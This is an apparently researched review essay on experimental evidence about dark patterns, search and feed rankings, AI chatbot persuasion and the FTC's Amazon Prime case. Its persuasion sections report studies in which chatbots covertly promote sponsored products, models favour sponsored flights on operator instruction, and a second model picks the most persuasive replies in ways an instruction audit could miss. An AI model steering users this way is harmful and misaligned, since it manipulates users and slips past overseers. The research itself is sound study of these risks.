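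Information performs worst in the trials that deserve the most weight. *Meta-analysis of randomised controlled trials testing behavioural interventions to promote household action* reports effects of about 0.05 for information and 0.08 for comparisons with other households, based on the largest climate trials in its sample. In one energy trial that Mertens and colleagues describe, regular letters comparing households' energy use with their neighbours' reduced use by an average of 2% across more than 600,000 households.

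The government trials provide little evidence about defaults. DellaVigna and Linos excluded the only trial that changed a default, so their average of 1.4 points mostly describes simpler letters, reminders and similar messages. They note that institutional constraints largely prevented the teams from using defaults. A company that designs its own sign-up page does not face those constraints.

The most famous figure on defaults comes from a comparison between European countries, not a randomised trial. Organ donor registration is nearly 60 percentage points higher in countries that register people unless they object than in countries where people have to sign up. But the opt-out countries count everyone who did nothing as a donor. The default may have changed what many people wanted, or only how the register recorded people who had never thought about it.

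A default can also save people trouble when it matches what most of them would choose. Farronato and colleagues used their data to estimate which cookie banner would leave consumers best off. The best banner had no dark patterns but treated people who ignored it as having accepted cookies. Letting people choose once in their browser for all websites did even better, mainly because it saved time.

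The DFA's proposed off switch would leave features such as autoplay on by default. If defaults are as strong as this evidence suggests, many people who would prefer autoplay off will keep it on. Kugler and colleagues' result on opting out of data sales is more encouraging, but it depended on people seeing the option, and a switch in a settings menu is easy to miss.

### What a company can find by testing many designs

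The average nudge may do very little, but a company can choose designs that work better than average. DellaVigna and Linos note that even in the government trials, an agency that tested several versions could adopt the best one and do better than the 1.4-point average. Mertens and colleagues estimated that about 15% of interventions backfire. These lower the average in a meta-analysis, but a company that measured such a result would drop the design.

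Effects also vary widely across other kinds of intervention. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) combined 269 meta-analyses of nudges, incentives and other techniques, covering 6,327 randomised trials. After correction for publication bias, the average effect was 0.063, and the standard deviation of the effects was about twice that, at 0.129.

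Suppose a company tests 1,000 versions of a sign-up screen. On average they make no difference to the usual sign-up rate of 3%, and their true effects follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. If the company shows each version to 100,000 visitors and keeps the one with the most sign-ups, the winner's true effect will be to add about 0.6 points, or a fifth more customers. If a few designs are much stronger than a bell curve would predict, as Replication Index suggests may be true of nudges, the winner could add more.

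With only 1,000 visitors per version, the winner would appear to add about 2 points but would really add about 0.2. The best result from many small studies is mostly due to luck, which is how publication bias misleads readers of journals. Big platforms such as Instagram have enough users to run many large tests, and picking the best result from those finds designs that work.

A small average effect in the research literature is therefore weak evidence that a particular company's interface is harmless, and the company's own test results are much better evidence. Luguri and Strahilevitz suspect that dark patterns have spread because companies' secret A/B tests showed they were profitable. They propose that regulators use similar tests to identify unlawfully manipulative designs. The difference between the control and mild groups in their experiment is an example of what such a test could measure.

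These findings would be harder to apply to a system that learns. Nearly all of these experiments used designs fixed in advance, and most recorded one decision per person, often with little or nothing at stake. Someone who meets the same trick every week may learn to spot it, or may give up and click "accept". The browser study followed people across many websites, but its extension assigned banners at random and didn't adapt them to each person's past behavior.

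A system that adapted to each visitor could have a larger effect than any fixed design. Suppose half of a shop's visitors are hurried and half are careful. A preselected extra adds 6 points to sales among hurried visitors but takes 2 points off among careful ones, who resent it. A long page of product warnings takes 2 points off among hurried visitors and adds 6 among careful ones. Each design adds 2 points on average, but software that learned from past clicks which design to show each visitor could add 6. A regulator who tested the two designs separately would find a 2-point gain for each, and would need the shop's records of who saw which design to discover the 6-point gain.

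## Experiments on search rankings and social media feeds

Ranking experiments usually keep the items the same and vary which ones people see first, whereas experiments on sign-up screens vary how an offer looks or how hard it is to refuse. Ordinary sales records are a poor substitute for ranking experiments because a good ranking puts good items at the top. If the first hotel on a page gets the most bookings, its position may have helped, or it may just be the best hotel. Researchers have to randomize the order to separate the effect of position from that of quality.

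### Hotels in random order

Between November 2012 and June 2013, the travel site Expedia showed some visitors its usual ranking of hotels and others a random one. Expedia later released the data, and *The Power of Rankings* (Ursu, 2016) analysed well over 100,000 of the searches. In the random lists, a hotel's position was unrelated to its quality, so if hotels in first place got more clicks than hotels in tenth, position was the only explanation.

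Ursu separately examined whether visitors clicked on a hotel to see its details and whether those who clicked then booked it. A higher position brought a hotel more clicks but made no difference to bookings once people had clicked. The order therefore affected which hotels people considered, but not how much they liked the ones they looked at.

This can still have a large effect on sales. Suppose 1,000 shoppers search for headphones, and 200 of them open a pair's page if it is listed first, but only 50 if it is listed tenth. Either way, one in ten of those who open the page buys the headphones, so the pair sells 20 units from first place and 5 from tenth. The shop can therefore quadruple the pair's sales by moving it from tenth to first, without changing anyone's opinion of it. Some shoppers might have preferred a cheaper pair but never opened its page.

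Ursu estimated that looking one place further down the list cost a visitor $1.92 on average. Earlier estimates were higher, probably because studies without randomly ordered lists attributed some of the effect of a hotel's own appeal to its position. The data cover only searches in which someone clicked on at least one hotel, so they can't be used to measure how many people a bad ranking drove away.

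A ranking that serves the company may cost customers little. In simulations with Expedia's data, ranking hotels to maximize revenue brought in up to 14.5% more than a random order. People who booked were $1.50 to $2.50 worse off than if the site had ranked hotels by what suited them, but $9 to $10 better off than with a random list. Expedia earns nothing from a hotel that nobody wants, which keeps its interests fairly close to its customers'. A company that earns money from every extra minute people spend on its feed has interests less close to its users'.

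Position has a similar effect on social media posts. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) showed 585 people screenshots of a popular Reddit feed, with the same posts in different places. Moving a post from the top to between sixth and tenth place cut the odds of engagement by about 40%. If 30% of people would engage with a post at the top, about 20% would engage with it in the lower position. Yet people judged the post just as relevant, trustworthy and well made in either place.

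### Biased search results and undecided voters

Web search results contain information that people use to form opinions. If a search engine puts articles that favour one candidate first, people will mostly read those, and may change their minds even if they don't think the order means anything.

Epstein and Robertson tested this in 2015 with a mock search engine. Participants read short descriptions of two candidates, said whom they would vote for, and then had up to 15 minutes to research the candidates before choosing again. Everyone could open the same web pages, but the order favoured one candidate, the other, or neither. The five experiments included more than 4,500 people in the United States and India. According to the main result, quoted in The Week's *Google's algorithm can sway undecided voters by more than 20 percent*, biased rankings could shift undecided voters' preferences by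 20% or more, and the researchers could mask the bias so that people showed no awareness of it.

The 20% figure measures how much the number of people choosing the favoured candidate grew, relative to the number who chose that candidate before the search. If 50 of 100 undecided voters preferred the candidate beforehand and 60 did afterwards, the shift is 20%, although only ten people moved. Zweig, in *Watching the watchers*, criticises how such figures reach the public, including Epstein's statement that a biased ranking can shift "as many as 80% of voters" in some groups. On this measure, a rise from 10 supporters to 18 would count as 80%. Even a 20% shift could matter in a close race. If a tenth of the electorate is undecided and ten in every hundred of them switch, the gap between two candidates changes by two percentage points.

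A more serious doubt is whether the result would hold in a real campaign. Many of the American participants were judging candidates they knew almost nothing about, from an Australian election. The search engine was their main source of information, and they chose again right after using it. The experiment in India avoided part of this problem by recruiting undecided voters during the 2014 national election. But it also measured preferences right after one session, while voters in a campaign have weeks to hear the other side.

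Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2018), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, repeated the experiment as part of a study of 3,600 people in 39 countries and found a shift of 39.0%. A warning that the results were biased reduced the shift to 22.1%, and a more detailed warning reduced it to 13.8%. Of the remedies they tested, only alternating the results between the two candidates eliminated the shift. The warnings were far more specific than a notice that a page uses AI, and a search engine could display one only after somebody had detected the bias.

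*Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* (Epstein and Li, 2024) extended the method beyond elections. Epstein led both the original work and the replications, so the replications show that the effect is repeatable in his set-up, but not that other researchers would find it in a more realistic one. A paper listed in *America's Digital Shield*, Epstein's 2023 testimony to the US Senate, offers an explanation. Simple searches reward people every day for trusting the top result, and people may carry that habit over to questions with no single right answer.

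### The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram

Only the company that runs a feed can change it on its own servers. Before the 2020 US presidential election, Meta agreed to do this for a group of academics. From 24 September to 23 December, Guess and colleagues gave randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, which lists the newest posts first, and left others with the usual algorithmic one. More than 20,000 people took part on each platform, and the results were published in 2023.

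The chronological feed made people use both platforms less. On Facebook, the group with the algorithmic feed spent 73% more time per day than the average American user. The group with the chronological feed spent 37% more, which is about a fifth less time than the algorithmic group. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that some of the lost time moved to TikTok and YouTube.

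On Facebook, the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while uncivil content fell by almost half. Yet Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on how much people knew about the election, whether they voted, or affective polarisation (how much people dislike supporters of the other party). Two related experiments had similar results. One removed reshared posts. The other, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, cut what 23,377 users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third and found no measurable effect on eight sets of attitudes.

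Meta controlled the platform throughout and helped shape the research questions and design. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, called the studies rigorous but said that "Meta set the agenda" in ways that affected the researchers' independence.

The experiment's timing is a separate problem. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed around the election, partly to reduce the reach of false claims about voter fraud, so the group with the algorithmic feed saw an unusual version of it for part of the experiment. Guess and colleagues reported 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. In another set of Meta data, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by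 about 24% in a period that overlapped with the experiment. Much of the algorithm's apparent advantage may therefore have come from temporary settings.

This criticism applies mainly to the findings about what people saw. It weakens the null result on attitudes less directly, because nobody knows whether the usual algorithm would have affected attitudes more. Meta has not published the dates and effects of most of the changes, so outsiders can't correct for them.

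### What people engage with and what they say they want

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports a February 2023 study that compared what Twitter's algorithm selected with what its users said they wanted. Twitter (now X) played no part in the study. For 806 American users, a browser extension collected the first ten posts the algorithm would have shown them and the ten newest posts from accounts they followed. Participants then rated the posts in random order, without being told which feed each came from.

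The algorithm picked posts that were angrier than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24. After reading its selections, people felt somewhat worse about their political opponents (0.17 standard deviations). Participants also said whether they wanted to see more posts like each one. Overall, they liked the algorithm's selections very slightly more than the chronological feed (0.06), but they liked its political posts less than the chronological feed's political posts (0.18).

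Twitter's own A/B tests had already shown that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the service. Time spent and stated preference therefore conflicted for political posts but roughly agreed for posts in general. This fits the idea that engagement is a poor guide to what people want from content that provokes a quick reaction. It gives less support to the broader claim that feeds ranked for engagement are full of things their users don't want.

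Ranking by stated preference can make a feed more one-sided. When Milli and colleagues rebuilt each person's feed from the posts that person said they wanted, it contained less anger and hostility. But most of the improvement came from removing posts by the reader's political opponents, including attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the opponents were about as common as before. Ranking the less hostile post higher when two were equally wanted reduced hostile posts without making the feed more one-sided. The researchers had only about 20 posts per person to choose from, half of which the algorithm had picked for engagement, so a platform with millions of posts might do better.

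### Changing a feed without the platform's help

A browser extension can also rearrange a feed after the platform has sent it. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that used this method on X with 1,256 Americans in the summer of 2024. A language model looked for hostile political posts, such as those expressing contempt for the other party or support for political violence. After three days without changes, the extension moved these posts down for some people and added more of them for others for a week, while control groups kept their normal feeds.

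People who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale than their control group did, and people who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each difference to about three years of the long-term rise in American polarisation. Both estimates are imprecise. The first could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees, but it is more convincing because showing people more hostile posts had the opposite effect. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so probably few guessed what answers the researchers hoped for.

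The first version of the paper reported no significant change in time spent on X. According to ScienceBlog's coverage of the version published in 2025, people who saw fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts in total, but engaged with a slightly higher share of the posts they saw. A platform that made this change might therefore lose some activity.

A longer experiment found that the effect on time spent varies by platform. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X at once, with 9,386 people over six months around the 2024 election. Some of the rankings promoted posts that showed compassion or curiosity, and another inserted news from a range of credible outlets. Across all five, the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5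 degrees. Time spent fell by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, but rose by 19 on X. The increase suggests that X had not already tuned its feed to keep people there for as long as possible.

The researchers tested ten main outcomes, which made it more likely that one would reach significance by chance. The effect on polarisation was 0.027 standard deviations and only just significant. It is still fairly credible, because all five rankings moved polarisation in the same direction and Piccardi and colleagues had found something similar. The new rankings had no significant effect on wellbeing, knowledge of the news or support for political violence, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The rankings were changed only on computers, so participants who mostly scrolled on their phones saw little of the new ranking.

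### Turning X's algorithm on and off

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used the two feeds that X already offered rather than inventing a new ranking. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 active American users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for an average of seven weeks. X was not involved. The researchers assigned the feeds at random, so some people switched feeds while others kept the one they had.

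| | Chronological users who stayed | Chronological users who switched | Algorithmic users who stayed | Algorithmic users who switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Called the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Had a negative view of Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

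Switching the algorithm on changed all four results, while switching it off changed none of them significantly. People who switched to the algorithm became 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on a combined measure of views on policy and current events. Neither switch changed affective polarisation, party loyalty or life satisfaction.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. X's algorithm showed more conservative posts and fewer posts from news organisations than the chronological feed did. Some people who switched to the algorithm began to follow conservative activists, whose posts would then also appear in their chronological feed. By their explanation, turning the algorithm off changed little for long-standing users because they already followed such accounts. In the table, new users of the algorithm do end up close to long-standing users.

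Another possible explanation is that the chronological users, who had deliberately chosen a non-default setting, react to an algorithm differently from other users. Adjusting for age, education and similar traits did not remove the asymmetry, but unmeasured differences could still explain it. The conservative direction of the effect is specific to X in 2023, and another platform's algorithm might push opinions the other way or not at all.

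If the explanation about followed accounts is right, the Facebook experiment could not have found the same effect, because it only turned the algorithm off. Users would also have less to gain from the DSA's requirement that large platforms offer a feed without profiling, because someone who switched after years on the personalised feed would keep the list of followed accounts it had helped to build.

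### Why time spent changes more than opinions

A new feed could cut people's time on Facebook by a fifth without changing their politics because every post affects whether they keep scrolling, while only some posts relate to politics. Suppose that 6 of the 100 posts a person sees each day are political, and a new ranking replaces two of them. The person also hears about politics from friends, television and other apps, so replacing those two posts may have little effect on their views.

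Companies also tune feeds to increase use, so it is unsurprising that use falls when they stop. Any effect on polarisation is a by-product and could be an increase or a decrease. Facebook's chronological feed showed people less incivility but more content from untrustworthy sources, and the two changes may have offset each other.

The choice of question also matters. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers behind the X experiment works, suggests that opinions on current issues may shift faster than deeper political identities. Guess and colleagues mostly measured slow-moving attitudes such as polarisation, while Gauthier and colleagues also asked about events in the news. Neither experiment changed polarisation.

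A null result also doesn't rule out small effects. On a yes-or-no question, a simple comparison between two groups of 10,000 people can't reliably detect a difference of less than about two percentage points. An effect that small would hardly matter to any one user, but it could decide a close election.

The same problem of size may explain the results on wellbeing. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* reports that using Facebook lowers wellbeing, whereas the experiments that changed a feed's order found no effect. Suppose that quitting a platform raises wellbeing by 0.1 standard deviations, and that a different feed cuts use by a fifth and brings a fifth of that benefit. Researchers would need about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect. The X experiment had fewer than 5,000 in total. People can also feel worse for a short time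 without a later survey showing it. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, hostile posts made people angrier while scrolling, but the difference had gone by the end of the week.

### Effects that field experiments miss

Each of these feed experiments changed the feed for a few thousand people while almost everyone else kept the old one, so journalists and politicians had no reason to write differently. If a platform changed the ranking for everyone, people who post for a living would soon learn which posts the new ranking placed higher. Participants in the Facebook experiment also kept seeing posts that their friends had found through the algorithm, which made the two groups more alike. Stray and colleagues expect a change for all users to reduce polarisation more than their experiment did, which is plausible but can't be tested with their experiment.

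*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) describes controlled experiments in which a personalised ranking that rewarded engagement made audiences more polarised and led them to consume more extreme content. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) uses a model to estimate what would happen if everyone had a chronological feed. Users would share 1.5 fewer posts each on average, though engagement rose in about a third of the simulations. Attention would also spread more evenly across the prominent accounts people already followed. However, the model leaves out the discovery of new accounts, which is how X's algorithm seems to have had its lasting effect.

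None of the feed experiments lasted longer than six months. Stray and colleagues think that was long enough for people to adjust, because industry experience suggests that users settle into a new ranking within about three months. That may be true of how much people use a platform, but it is weak evidence about tastes or friendships that develop over years. Most participants have also used the normal feed for a long time before an experiment begins, so researchers can't observe what they would have been like without it. A platform could randomise the feeds of new users and follow them for several years, which outside researchers could hardly do with a browser extension.

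Averages can hide serious harm to a small group. If a ranking lowered the wellbeing of 1% of users by one standard deviation and didn't affect anyone else, the average would fall by 0.01 standard deviations, and researchers would need about 157,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. In a study of 5,000, only about 50 participants would be affected, and the researchers wouldn't know which ones. Even the X experiment was too small to compare groups of users reliably, though its effects seemed to come mainly from Republicans and independents.

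These studies may leave out the people most at risk. The feed experiments recruited American adults who agreed to take part, whereas many of the new laws on feeds aim to protect children. People who can't stop scrolling in the middle of the night may also be less likely to finish a series of surveys. The platforms already have records of this nighttime use and could check whether a new ranking increases it most among the people who already sleep least.

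## Experiments on persuasion by conversation

Unlike a feed or a results page, a chatbot can answer a person's objections and adapt to their replies. If this makes chatbots much more persuasive than feeds and results pages, lawmakers have a good reason to place some duties only on AI that interacts with people. Several large experiments since 2025 have measured how persuasive chatbots are, though very few compare them with a ranked list.

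### Conversations compared with written messages

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Some participants instead read a 200-word argument written by a model.

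The conversations moved opinions further than the written argument did, by 2.9 points (41% more) with GPT-4o and 3.6 points (52% more) with GPT-4.5. Reading the argument therefore had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. These differences may overstate what the back-and-forth adds. Most people can read the 200-word argument in about a minute, so those who had a conversation spent much longer on the topic and probably saw more arguments.

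*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for conversation over single messages. In two American studies with about 1,800 people each, GPT-4 argued about immigration or about teachers' political views in the classroom. Single messages and six-turn conversations moved opinions by roughly 2.5 to 4 points. But the studies could reliably detect only differences of two points or more. If a message moved opinions by 3 points and a conversation did 50% better, the gap would be 1.5 points, which the researchers could easily have missed. The results are therefore compatible with a modest advantage for conversation.

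### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The amount of information seems to matter most. In the British experiments, models told to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in each conversation and found that each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

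*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) later tested this more directly by slowing the AI down. The study set AI systems against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and the AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it, though it still moved opinions by nearly 10 points.

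The claims don't have to be true to persuade people. Participants who heard more false claims were hardly more likely to think that their partner had made things up. In the 2025 experiments, telling one version of GPT-4o to use facts lowered the share of its claims that were accurate from 78% to 62%. But telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive, so the errors were probably a by-product of making so many claims.

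Giving the models information about the user added an average of 0.43 points across several methods, much less than many people feared. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) initially reported a larger benefit in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, a study in which 900 people debated either GPT-4 or another person. GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents when it knew facts such as the participant's age and politics. But the paper's claim that this version also beat GPT-4 without the data rested on a calculation error, which the same researchers acknowledge in *Author Correction* (2026). The corrected difference is not statistically significant.

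Training can matter more, and one of the methods has the chatbot rank its own possible replies, much as a feed ranks posts. At each turn of the conversation, a model wrote at least 12 possible replies. A second model, trained on earlier conversations, predicted how far each reply would change the person's mind, and the system showed the person only the one with the highest score. This added 2.3 points to the persuasiveness of open-source models but only about 0.6 to commercial ones.

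### Actions and lasting effects

People who change their opinion on a survey may not change how they vote or what they buy. In two studies with 14,779 British adults, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models encourage people to sign real petitions. In the second study, the conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The versions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Filling the conversation with facts about the issue was the best way to change opinions but the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign.

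The study with debaters also included an experiment on donations. People gave about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI than after a neutral chat. Professional fundraisers raised donations by about 7 pence. When participants could donate again four and a half months later, neither the AI conversations nor those with fundraisers had a detectable effect.

Most of a single conversation's effect on opinion also fades within months, though some of it can last. In the 2025 experiments, about 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the study with debaters, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, while the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable.

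Views on candidates seem harder to move than views on policy. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested chatbots that argued for a leading candidate in American, Canadian and Polish elections. In the United States, the chatbots shifted support by nearly four points on a 100-point scale after about six minutes, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*. That is more than video advertisements usually achieve. The participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so ignorance of its purpose can't explain the result.

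### A chatbot and a results page offering the same books

The most useful comparison for ranking systems comes from a shopping task. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. The software randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so people who ignored the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time. The last column below gives people's average accuracy in identifying the promoted books, counting those who noticed no bias as zero.

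| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot with sponsored books first and neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them secretly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

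The neutral chatbot did not steer significantly more people than the search page. Steering increased greatly when the chatbot was instructed to promote sponsored books. It then praised those books at length and described the others flatly, with added warnings. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations with more of these warnings and flat descriptions. Outright false claims were rare, so an overseer who checked only for lies would miss most of the steering.

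But the search page was a weak test of what ranking can do, because it moved sponsored books only to the top of the ten-book page they were already on. A real shop can move a product from the fifth page to the first, or leave competing products out of the results. The book experiment does not contradict the effect of position on clicks in the Expedia data.

The experiment also changed two things at once, because the promotional chatbot added both conversation and persuasive text. A shop could have a language model rewrite its product descriptions to favour sponsored books and show the new descriptions on an ordinary results page. Salvi and colleagues did not test such a page, so we don't know how much of the rise from 26.8% to 61.2% depended on the conversation.

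The stakes were also low. After choosing, people could swap their book for a $1 bonus, and more than 60% in every group took the money. People who care so little about a book may be easier to steer than someone buying headphones for €180. But people the chatbot had steered kept their books about as often as everyone else. When they learned which books were sponsored, about 5% changed their minds.

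### Why chatbot and feed effects are hard to compare

A 10-point change in opinion after a conversation can't be reliably compared with a 2-degree change in feelings towards the other party caused by a feed. The first is a change in agreement with one policy statement, often on a subject the person had thought little about, while the second is a change in a long-standing feeling that the AI in the policy experiments never tried to change. The petition study found no correlation between effects on opinions and on actions even within the same conversations, so converting between such different scales would be guesswork.

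The comparison groups also differ. A persuasion trial compares an AI that argues for a position with one that chats about something neutral. Most feed trials compare two rankings of posts. Both rankings may influence people, and neither is built to promote a particular view. A ranking built to change one opinion might have a larger effect than those trials found.

The persuasion trials also differ from feeds in the length and frequency of exposure. Participants gave one subject their attention for several minutes, and the researchers measured the result straight away. Someone scrolling a feed may see a post for only two seconds, but may also see similar posts every day for years. Paying participants helps hold their attention in a conversation, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long political discussions with an AI without being paid.

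Everyday shopping gives a better idea of how often people follow a chatbot's advice. In *Straight to the Product*, Iannelli and Ai (2026) tracked people's conversations with AI assistants and their later visits to 20 large retailers. Within a day of an assistant naming a specific product at a shop they hadn't visited that week, 2.07% of people went to the product's page, compared with 0.02% in earlier weeks (a hundredfold increase). The study was observational and recorded visits, not purchases, but 2% is still a useful contrast with the 61% in an experiment where everyone had to pick a book.

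### How a small effect can outweigh a large one

A system's total influence depends on how many people it reaches and how strongly it affects each of them. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that reach usually matters more, because popular content can reach a hundred times as many people as typical content but is rarely a hundred times as persuasive.

Suppose a campaign's chatbot changes the votes of 5 in every 100 people who talk to it, and 20,000 people do. The campaign gains 1,000 votes. Suppose also that a change to a feed's ranking changes the votes of only 1 in every 1,000 users, but the feed has 5 million users. That changes 5,000 votes. The chatbot is 50 times as persuasive per person but has a fifth of the total effect, and it would need 100,000 users to match the feed. If its effect faded as much as the changes in opinion did in the study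 with debaters, only about 150 of the 1,000 votes would remain by an election ten months later, whereas the feed could keep influencing people until polling day.

The Facebook and Instagram experiments could not have detected an effect as small as 1 in 1,000, so the example shows only what feeds could do.

Real sales data show the same pattern. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports randomised experiments at a large online retailer. A chatbot that answered questions before a purchase raised sales by 16.3% among 44,614 customers, compared with an automatic reply that no help was available. A system that changed search results by interpreting queries better raised sales by about 2–3% among 1.85 million customers. Based on average spending in each experiment, if every customer in the chatbot experiment had used the chatbot, it would have added about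 27 cents per customer, or roughly $12,000 over two months. The search system, used by everyone in its experiment, would have added 4 to 7 cents per customer, or about $80,000 to $120,000 over nine days.

The experiments show only that the system with the smaller effect per person can have the larger effect overall. Neither system necessarily manipulated anyone. The chatbot gave answers to people who would otherwise have had none, and returns did not rise.

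Feeds may not keep their advantage in reach. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week. If a company made its chatbot favour certain products or candidates, it could reach a large audience and have a strong effect on each person.

### When the chatbot is also a ranking system

Many assistants already contain a ranking system. In the book experiment, the chatbot searched the catalogue with a tool that returned five books at a time, so the tool had excluded nearly all the books before the chatbot described any. An assistant can also do the ranking itself, and sellers can influence that ranking. *GEO-BENCH* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that rewriting a product's description can move the product up a language model's list.

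The operator can influence the ranking too. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) cites a test of 23 models. When the operator gently instructed them to favour a sponsored flight, most recommended it even though it cost about twice as much. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026, though a labelled advertisement is different from a hidden instruction to favour a sponsor.

Suppose the shop's assistant describes three pairs of headphones fairly but always puts the most profitable pair first and leaves out a cheaper one. A notice saying that the assistant is an AI would not reveal the ordering or the omission. Participants in the book experiment already knew that they were using a chatbot, yet those who saw neutral descriptions hardly ever noticed which books it was promoting. In the debates with GPT-4, about three-quarters of people recognised that their opponent was an AI. Those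 who thought so moved further towards its position, though this belief may not have caused the change.

A more specific notice helps somewhat. The warning and the "Sponsored" labels roughly doubled people's accuracy in spotting promotion. The share who chose a sponsored book fell by 5.7 percentage points, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about 12 points to a small rise. Labels also can't reveal products that an assistant left out.

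Users who know what to ask can reduce sponsored recommendations themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* tested short requests that users could add to their questions. The most effective request cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open-source models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. A table makes prices easy to compare, but only for the options the assistant includes. A shopper who trusts the assistant also has little reason to ask for a table.

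### What an interaction rule would cover

The book experiment gives lawmakers a good reason to be stricter with chatbots that promote products. With the same catalogue, a chatbot instructed to persuade steered far more people than a search page did. But a neutral chatbot and the search page had similar effects, and a rule that covers every conversation would treat both chatbots alike and leave out the search page. A duty that depended on whether the operator had told the system to favour certain products would better separate persuasive systems from neutral ones, and it could also apply to search pages.

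Salvi and colleagues suggest separating recommendations from commercial aims, having independent auditors check chatbots' instructions, and limiting the persuasive techniques chatbots may use. An auditor could easily find an instruction to promote certain books. But a company could instead train a second model to predict which reply will sell the most and have the chatbot send that one, as the political experiments did to choose persuasive replies. The chatbot's instructions might then look harmless. To detect the steering, the auditor would need to know what score the system was optimizing and how its replies changed what people bought, the same evidence needed to audit a feed.

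## Enforcement against deceptive interfaces

Authorities have already obtained company records showing how a design changes what people do, in cases about interfaces simpler than chatbots or feeds. The most detailed examples come from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. In June 2023, it sued Amazon over Prime, a paid membership that includes faster delivery, video and music.

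The FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023) gives only the agency's side, and Amazon settled before a jury could decide the allegations. The *Order* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington reproduces many of the pages customers saw, which makes their contents easier to establish.

### How the checkout led to Prime

Prime cost $14.99 a month or $139 a year, and most members joined through a free trial that Amazon offered during checkout. Before October 2022, one version of the checkout on a computer began with a list of delivery options, on which Amazon had preselected free delivery with a Prime trial. The shopper then provided a payment method on a page that didn't mention Prime.

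A full page about Prime then interrupted the checkout, whichever delivery option the shopper had chosen. In a 2018 version, a large orange button was labeled "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping", and a small blue link was labeled "No thanks, I do not want fast, free shipping". Clicking the button enrolled the shopper in a Prime trial, even if they then decided not to buy the headphones. The trial became a paid membership after 30 days. The price and the automatic renewal appeared in small print at the bottom of the page.

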